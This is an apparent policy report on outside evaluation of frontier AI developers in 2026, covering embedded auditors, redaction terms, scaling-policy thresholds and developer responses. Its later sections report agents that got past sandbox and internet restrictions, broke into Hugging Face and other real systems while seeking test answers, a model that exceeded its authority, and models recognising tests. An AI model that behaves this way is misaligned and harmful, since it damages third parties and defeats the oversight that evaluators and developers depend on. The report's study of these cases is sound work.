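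Another proposal would have the government license auditors. Fathom, a policy non-profit, published a plan for this in 2025 and helped draft the part of the FRONTIER Act that would put it into federal law. Andrew Freedman, its chief executive, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on the big developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". Licensing can exclude the worst auditors, but if developers still choose and pay their auditors, the most lenient licensed ones will have an advantage.

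### What the evaluator gets to see

An evaluator with secure funding can still reach the wrong conclusion if the developer shows it the wrong version of a model. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes one such case. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the UK AI Security Institute needed only six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around the model's safeguards. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed the fix, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration. The public therefore had only OpenAI's assurance about the new safeguards.

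The problem arose earlier with GPT-4. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes a passage saying that METR's predecessor would have to test the final version of that model before anyone could reliably judge its riskier abilities.

Missing records can mislead evaluators as badly as the wrong model can. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI on the Hugging Face investigation but, according to The Indian Express, spent six there over three visits. OpenAI produced a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the investigators pointed out gaps. Under the original schedule, they would have drawn their conclusions from the incomplete set. They praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them.

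### Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's

Embedding evaluators is supposed to make such gaps easier to notice. Amodei promised in September 2026 that embedded evaluators could publish their main findings without editorial control, and OpenAI promised editorial independence a few days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

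A week later Anthropic announced its agreement with METR. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), which quotes the announcement, reported that the six embedded employees received company computers and office space. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged information and details of the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and safety practices, but it can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories.

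Accounts differ on what those categories are. A Reuters story carried by the broadcaster CNA reported that METR would not see customer data, privileged information or model architecture at all. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* and a shorter CNA story listed much the same three as grounds for redaction. The difference matters because METR can tell readers that Anthropic has removed a piece of evidence, but it can't assess evidence it never saw.

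METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier system. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but may also publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review.

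It makes sense to start a new evaluator on a small job, since it has yet to show that it can keep secrets and understand the systems. But Anthropic decides which evaluators to promote, so one in the lowest tier has a reason to write a first report that Anthropic will like. METR was promoted after a critical review, which is some evidence that criticism doesn't rule out promotion. But METR was already the best-known organisation in the field, and a less famous evaluator might worry more that criticism would hurt its chances.

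OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November 2026, with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, both quoted OpenAI's description of what each would do:

- **Apollo Research** will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
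- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a second METR assessment, of its monitoring.
- **Transluce**, another AI evaluator, will look for gaps in the tests of alignment that OpenAI runs after training.
- **Goodfire**, a company that specialises in interpretability, will study the insides of models to help monitor and debug training.

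The four roles differ in independence. METR may set its own priorities within the chosen training run, but its first assessment won't cover problems in other runs. Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which led Mowshowitz to compare its role to contract work. He also relayed a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined.

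Apollo Research published the most detail. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. They will publish two reports, including a list of the questions they could not assess. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold data just because they are unfavourable.

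| Term | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six, for four months |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Four claims about subversion, for agreed models and periods |
| Internal systems | Roughly what Anthropic's risk-assessment teams can use | Code, data and models relevant to the four claims |
| Conversations with employees | Employees may share information as with a colleague, with some exceptions | Employees whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo may suggest others |
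| Company's control over the report | No veto; redactions in predefined categories | May request redaction of confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion |
| What the evaluator may say about redactions | What kind they are and whether they were justified | How they affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |

Under the strictest of its terms, Apollo Research cannot publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo Research can look for the system's logs, if they fall within the agreed scope, or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declines, Apollo Research can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, but it can't publish what the engineer said.

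This rule is defensible because the engineer may be mistaken, and a log is better evidence than a remark over lunch. But it lets OpenAI reduce a specific allegation to a general caveat. A weaker rule could let Apollo Research publish the engineer's account, marked as unconfirmed, next to OpenAI's reply. That would protect OpenAI against false claims nearly as well.

### Was this "employee-like access"?

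Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems. Several AI safety researchers told NPR that the November terms fell far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that the scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

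She thought conversations with employees were especially valuable because "they help you find your blind spots". An evaluator with a list of approved contacts can get good answers to its questions, but is less likely to hear about a problem it didn't know to ask about. If an employee who is not on the list approaches Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them.

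OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can use a process to get statements from the company about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. UA.News reported that Apollo Research called the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights.

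The critics are right about the plain meaning of the words, since an ordinary employee can read Slack and talk to colleagues without a list. In its announcement, OpenAI promised only "some of the same internal resources our researchers use" and presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House Accord. According to Mowshowitz, the announcement did not mention Altman's pledge. He also thought the programme valuable and the four organisations credible, and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to do it. A narrow assessment may produce clearer answers than a broad one, as long as readers don't mistake a finding about four claims for a judgement on the whole company.

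### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The limits on talking to employees drew more attention because of a dispute that had begun weeks earlier. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations,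 and he denied sharing any intellectual property.

Wang, by contrast, said that OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), she said she had once needed the inbox for her work and could not get the IT department to remove her access. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the three researchers' letter said she had clicked on a sensitive email by accident and told an executive.

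OpenAI said that all three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it wrote that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described, and that the firings "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". It told NPR that the three had broken policies more than once, and that the mishandling was not limited to their work with an outside evaluation group. METR declined to comment.

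The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI has not said what the further breach was, and the researchers can describe only what they did and what the company told them. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz was inclined to doubt the company because of its record, but accepted that it might have legal and ethical reasons for saying so little.

Even if OpenAI's account is correct, the dismissals may discourage the conversations that embedded evaluators need. Employees know that their colleagues lost their jobs after a dispute partly about contact with evaluators, but not which actions broke the rules. Balesni wrote on X that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones. The letter therefore asked OpenAI to explain how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A list of approved contacts does this for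 the people on it, but everyone else now has a strong reason to avoid the evaluators.

The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included keeping its promise to embed outside auditors. METR was among the four organisations OpenAI announced in November.

### Reading a redacted report

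An evaluator who sees confidential evidence can't publish all of it. A description of how to disable a monitoring system, for example, would help the people or models that the system is meant to stop. Readers therefore need a way to tell whether a developer removed a passage because it was sensitive or because it reflected badly on the developer.

The terms governing what an evaluator may reveal about redactions vary widely. The most restrictive applied to a pilot at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the company's monitoring of its agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so.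 They said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

In the invented case, the developer replaced a score of 7 out of 20 with a sentence about "some ability on cyber tasks". Under the pilot's terms, readers would see only that sentence and might take it for the whole finding. OpenAI describes its standard practice as letting evaluators disclose whether the company made major redactions, so readers would know that something was missing. Under Apollo Research's terms, the evaluator could add that readers can't judge the size of the risk without the missing evidence. Under METR's terms with Anthropic, it could also say it thought the redaction was unjustified. Readers wouldn't learn the score under any of these arrangements, though under the last two the evaluator could still publish its conclusion that the model was dangerous.

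To disclose redactions in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR compares the original report with the public version. In its review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria, including their scope, and tried to mark every place where its conclusions drew on non-public evidence. An earlier review by METR (2025) listed the kinds of evidence in the public report, such as test results and information about safeguards.

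With that information, a reader can check some of the argument. If a conclusion relies on public test results, another expert can examine them and disagree. If it relies on something confidential, the reader can see which conclusion is affected and whether the evaluator thinks the redaction was fair, but can't check whether the evaluator understood the confidential evidence correctly. Even narrow redaction rules may leave little evidence. Anthropic, for example, redacted most of what METR found most informative in its assessment of how far AI was speeding up the company's research.

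A developer can influence a report in ways that don't show up as redactions. METR and Redwood Research edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report after comments from OpenAI, The Indian Express reported. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions of non-public information, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. But they also said their judgement in drafting, editing and redacting was influenced by a worry that, if the report put developers off, companies might not invite outside evaluators in after the next serious incident. Neither organisation needed OpenAI's money, but the prospect of losing access still affected what they wrote, and readers know this only because the two organisations chose to disclose it.

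More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a letter calling for evaluators to control their own findings and be protected from retaliation. Brundage and colleagues also proposed that auditors give the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to a regulator, while the public receives a summary or a redacted version. A regulator with both versions could object if the company had removed an embarrassing result that contained no secret.

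## What developers do after a concerning result

Even an uncensored report reduces risk only if somebody acts on it. The law seldom requires a particular response, so the response depends mostly on what developers have promised and whether they keep those promises. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both reached thresholds that count as serious under their own policies. They restricted access, strengthened controls and, in one case, shelved a model. But the broadest halts to training came after AI agents had got past their controls.

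### What an if-then commitment has to specify

The if-then commitment in the invented case has a threshold (5 successes in 20 attempts) and a required measure (a reliable filter before release). It does not specify who decides, by when, or with what exceptions.

It matters who decides, because even a numerical threshold has to be interpreted. Someone has to judge whether successes that took a week of elicitation count and whether a filter that stops 95 per cent of requests is reliable enough, and a head of sales would probably judge differently from a head of security.

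A deadline has to run from an event that the developer can't postpone, such as the evaluator's report. If the company instead has 30 days from its own formal finding that the model crossed the threshold, it can gain time by continuing to study the data. Some measures take so long that developers have to begin them well before a model reaches the threshold. Engineers may be able to build a filter in a month, but protecting a model's weights from a foreign intelligence service could take years.

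Exceptions cause the most trouble when they depend on competitors. Suppose three developers each promise to hold back a dangerous model unless a rival has already released a similar one. Once the least careful developer releases its model, the other two are free to follow. But a company that allows no exception may lose its customers to that rival without making anyone safer. Anthropic and OpenAI have both made allowances for what competitors do.

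### Anthropic's policy before and after version 3.0

Anthropic published its first *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. Under the May 2025 version, the company could deploy or store a model only if the model was far enough below every capability threshold, or if it had crossed one and Anthropic had added stronger safeguards and tested the model again to confirm that it needed no further ones. The rule covered storage because someone could steal a model that was never released.

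Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic had pledged to stop training any model that reached a certain threshold unless the company could be certain that the model would be safe. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, released on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

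The new version relies more on explanation than on triggers. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of planned improvements. Its chief executive and board are among those who can veto big advances in capability. The company also separates its own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (April 2026), Anthropic still calls the policy a voluntary framework that it will continually update.

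One threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects two years of normal progress in its models' capabilities within one year. This counts only if AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the speedup and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

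Anthropic's plans for this threshold include recording all critical AI development activity, using AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, doing ambitious security research, and testing alignment systematically. It also recommends more demanding measures for the industry, but says it cannot commit to following them alone. Earlier versions required safeguards at a threshold for accelerated progress, according to Anthropic's notes on them.

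*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post defending the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That is true, but many people had understood the commitments as firm. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz called the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and argued that Anthropic had broken promises people relied on, making it harder for companies and governments to trust each other's promises later.

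GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, took a position between the two. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, its analysts preferred that Anthropic be honest about its constraints rather than make commitments it would not keep. They welcomed the new reports, though these still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

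The change also makes the policy harder for outsiders to check. Under the old text, they could ask whether the required safeguards were in place, but now they have to judge whether Anthropic's argument about the risk is sound, which takes expertise and access to confidential evidence.

But a firm rule doesn't guarantee that staff will carry it out. Anthropic first deployed models with filters against biological-weapons requests in May 2025, while the old policy was in force. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not cover the contractor chats until April 2026. Suchman would have called this implementation failure. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 Risk Report, a type of document that version 3.0 introduced.

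Anthropic reviewed its original theory of change when it released version 3.0 of its policy. According to Mowshowitz, the company concluded that the policy had led it to build stronger safeguards, had encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks, and had influenced the laws in California and New York. The company also concluded that the policy had not produced agreement about how dangerous particular models were, and that governments had acted slowly.

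### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, so it must have adequate safeguards before deployment. Safeguards are also required during development if a model reaches the Critical level, where it could open new routes to severe harm.

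At OpenAI, a group of internal safety leaders reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the company's leadership makes the final decision. In the invented case, the head of security would therefore have a formal way to advise the chief executive but still could not delay the launch.

OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions make the exception harder to abuse than an unexplained policy change, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

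| | Anthropic, May 2025 | Anthropic since version 3.0 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Set capability levels | For AI research, a model that can replace the research staff, or a doubling of the pace of progress | High and Critical levels in three areas |
| Who decides | Anthropic | Anthropic, with vetoes for its board and chief executive, among others | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
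| Required measure | Stronger safeguards and another test | Planned security, monitoring and alignment work; Risk Reports | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk |
| Deadline | Before deployment or storage | Planned work due by the time Anthropic reaches the threshold | Before deployment for High; during development as well for Critical |
| Allowance for competitors | Anthropic warned that it might drop commitments that others did not match | No commitment to follow the industry-wide recommendations alone | Lower requirements, on stated conditions |

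### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. It published two reports on 5 November. The main one assessed how fast Anthropic's models were improving, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop progress from accelerating further. This project was separate from the arrangement for embedded evaluators.

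METR's researchers saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training methods and computing power, staff surveys, and internal documents. They also interviewed about 15 employees. Mowshowitz quotes METR's view that the two Anthropic researchers it worked with most closely were the company's leading experts on measuring this acceleration. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive and kept some topics out of the interviews.

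The main measurement used an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models improved on this index before and after October 2025. It estimated that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The public cannot see much of this evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that METR's data included three unreleased models, which Anthropic finished training between July and October. In its documentation for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. An outsider who used only public models could have concluded that the underlying pace had hardly changed.

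METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but could not explain why it lasted. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would have contributed 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, enough to raise the pace to about 1.7 on its own. That is less than a doubling, but Anthropic's threshold requires only that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of one.

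In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the best internal model gave a far higher figure, estimating on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same amount. If an engineer writes code 12 times as fast but still waits three days for an experiment to finish, the project may speed up only slightly.

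The benchmark estimate has weaknesses too. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in messier work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. If the normal pace were 20 per cent higher than the one METR measured, the estimate would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6. But the acceleration might increase as AI takes over more of the research.

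Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, although it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the following 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the project. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* also mentioned some disagreement within METR's team.

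### Had Anthropic reached the threshold?

METR's other report reviewed the AI research section of Anthropic's August Risk Report, which covered the period up to 15 July. Anthropic wrote that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the confidential version.

The public statement was therefore literally true, but readers could not tell from it how close Anthropic was to the threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded the public report understated the acceleration overall. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

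The October estimate was also inconclusive. Treating METR's confidence interval as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale implies roughly a 40 per cent chance that the true figure is above 2. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the main report and Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold.

A threshold meant as an early warning shouldn't require statistical proof, because by the time benchmark scores show that progress has doubled, the research behind those models is finished. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before automating it completely. Allowing Anthropic to count expected progress addresses the delay, but it makes the decision depend on forecasts that outsiders can't see.

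### The redactions and Anthropic's reply

Anthropic heavily redacted METR's full report, which was about 100 pages long. METR could still publish its broadest conclusions about risk, and it added a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. The evidence it could not share included forecasts for future models.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied on the day of publication. In his post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would make the risks worse.

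His argument is plausible, because a list of the most effective ways to speed up AI research would be very useful to a rival. The argument justifies keeping the details from the public and competitors, but not from a government body that can keep secrets. Mowshowitz endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company, which would let legislators read the evidence without revealing it to rivals.

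McCandlish also promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace, where it stood under the Responsible Scaling Policy, and new steps on safety and security. On 10 November, before publishing such a report, Anthropic disclosed in its share prospectus that it had determined it met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on its current models.

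Zinner compared three versions of the prospectus. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before, and warned that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. Eight days later, it said it had met the threshold.

METR's report may have hastened the decision, but the order of events doesn't prove it. Anthropic issued its warning on 2 November, before METR published, although METR had already spent 11 weeks inside the company. Anthropic also had its own data and was preparing to sell shares. American securities law makes companies liable for misleading investors in a prospectus, so this disclosure was less voluntary than a blog post would have been.

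As of 12 November, Zinner had found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications and would publish more reports. It had not publicly announced any change in how it trained or released models in response to the determination. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two variants of one model, the day before. It had written that it didn't consider Mythos 5.2 itself to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

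That release did not break the policy, which doesn't prohibit releasing models once Anthropic meets this threshold. The policy does call for monitoring and security work, much of which outsiders can't see. METR or another evaluator would have to check whether Anthropic had finished it in time.

### Two Astra models at OpenAI

GPT-6 Astra was a test of OpenAI's promise about models at the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached that level in cybersecurity. The Reuters article *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* reported that the company had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, and began a limited release two days later.

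OpenAI reserved the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers, while the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. This is close to how an if-then commitment should work. OpenAI acted without waiting to confirm that the model had crossed a capability threshold, and it added safeguards during development as well as at release.

The case is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because OpenAI judged its own safeguards, so outsiders know that it took measures but not whether they were enough. Also, if OpenAI had to pause some internal work in August, part of the development had presumably been going ahead under weaker controls until then. A developer can't easily meet a duty to protect a model during development if it learns late in development that the duty applies.

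OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra publicly in October but shelved it after internal tests showed that it did not reliably stay within the limits of its authority. Reuters reported this on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. This is the clearest case here of an evaluation stopping a launch.

The 2025 framework contains no obvious rule requiring this, because its High and Critical levels measure capabilities and exceeding authority is a propensity. OpenAI had listed "undermining safeguards" and "long-range autonomy" only as research categories, for which it was still developing tests. The company could therefore have released the model without clearly crossing a published threshold. Its agents had already caused serious incidents that summer, which must have made it easier to argue internally for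 caution.

OpenAI has since documented a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Shelving one version can be the right response if the next one is safer. But GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, so better behaviour in the same tests would not be enough to show that OpenAI had solved the problem.

### Pauses after real incidents

OpenAI's longest pauses followed things its agents had actually done. On 20 July, the company found that its agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face. On 18 August, it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August.

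The September pause was broader. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, an agent in a training run on 20 September bypassed its internet restrictions and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September it had said it would also pause all other training, evaluation and use involving tools for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

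Anthropic took narrower measures after its models breached outside organisations during misconfigured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

These pauses don't show that evaluations lead to action, even though the Hugging Face attack began during a test. The intrusion into another company's servers was the worrying evidence, and it would have been just as worrying if the test had never produced a score. An incident is also harder to dismiss than a test result. Nobody can say that the simulated network was unrealistic when the network was real, and the victims can complain or sue.

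It is also easier to decide when to end a pause that followed an incident. If an agent escapes through a gap in the internet filter, engineers can close the gap and restart. They have no similar fix for a finding that AI research is going twice as fast. This may partly explain why OpenAI halted training while Anthropic promised further reports.

| Case | Kind of evidence | Who found what | What the developer had promised | What it did | How soon |
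|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster AI research at Anthropic | Evaluation | METR found that progress had roughly doubled; Anthropic determined that it met its threshold | Security, monitoring and alignment work; no pause | Disclosed the determination and promised further reports | Five days after METR published |
| GPT-6 Astra | Evaluation | OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity, then confirmed it | Adequate safeguards during development and before release | Paused some internal work and restricted the release | Release began 27 days after the first announcement |
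| GPT-6.1 Astra | Evaluation | OpenAI found that the model did not reliably stay within its authority | No clear threshold for this behaviour | Shelved the model | Before the planned October release |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Incident | OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents | No pause rule for incidents in its 2025 announcement | Paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest run | Announced 29 days after the discovery |
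| Agent that got around internet restrictions | Incident | OpenAI found that an agent in training had reached an outside chatbot | No pause rule for incidents in its 2025 announcement | Stopped the run, then paused other work involving tools | Wider pause within five days |

### How far voluntary action goes

OpenAI gave up a planned launch though no law required it to, so voluntary commitments can influence what developers do. Amodei made a similar case for Anthropic in a reply to the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, citing the company's strict biological filters, its delay in releasing its Mythos model and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz agreed that such decisions had cost the company a lot.

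Most of these measures let the company keep developing better models. A filter blocks one use of a model while the company sells the others, and a delay of a few weeks can cost less than a scandal. Anthropic's research threshold is harder to address because the danger comes from the pace of development. The company can improve security and monitoring as development speeds up, but these may not be enough if the models change too quickly for anyone to understand them.

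Slowing down would go against what Anthropic has told investors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the prospectus as putting AI that improves AI at the core of the business plan and warning that the company would lose to its rivals if it failed. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. Those bills would make a long delay to its next model very expensive.

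Amodei called for a slower pace in September, but Anthropic does not intend to slow down alone. These positions are consistent, because a developer that stops while the others continue loses revenue and influence, and the danger grows almost as fast. But the same reasoning applies to every developer, so each can sincerely favour a slowdown while none begins one. A legal rule that applied to all of them would remove this particular excuse.

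The known cases may also give a misleading idea of how often developers act. Outsiders usually learn of a bad result because the company publishes it, an evaluator is free to mention it or a journalist finds out. A developer might fix or ignore ten problems without anyone outside knowing. Five cases from two companies show that a voluntary response is possible, but not what proportion of concerning results get one.

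California requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, which could help hold them to their promises. But Calvin complained that Anthropic was the first company to write a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and that the weaker document has no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses models internally. If Anthropic relies on that document to comply with California's law, the state can penalise it for breaking the weaker promises but not the stronger ones.

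## Indirect effects on research, policy and risk

An evaluation can have effects even if it doesn't change the developer's plans for the tested model. Researchers may learn how to build safer models, legislators may find the result convincing, and developers may take more care because they expect somebody to check. Evaluations can also do damage. In 2026, models broke into real organisations' systems during developers' tests.

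### Breaches during testing

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models with reduced safeguards. It had meant to keep the AI agents off the internet and apart from one another, but they got around both restrictions. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform, and then into Hugging Face, where they obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. They also took control of a research cluster inside OpenAI.

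The agents broke in to look for answers to the test, but this did not improve their scores. Most already had the right answer and carried on because they wrongly believed that the scoring software would also check how they had found it.

OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July, and Anthropic responded by searching 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside company that provided the test environment. In the worst case, a model got into a database holding several hundred rows of a company's real data. In another, malicious software that a model had published ran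 on 15 real systems. The two organisations that Anthropic initially reached had not noticed anything.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in the last week of July, disclosed in its *Incident Report*. It had deliberately given the agents internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The attempts failed and AISI knew of no real-world harm, according to a passage from its technical paper that Willison (2026) quoted. But Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reported that the behaviour was more severe than AISI had anticipated.

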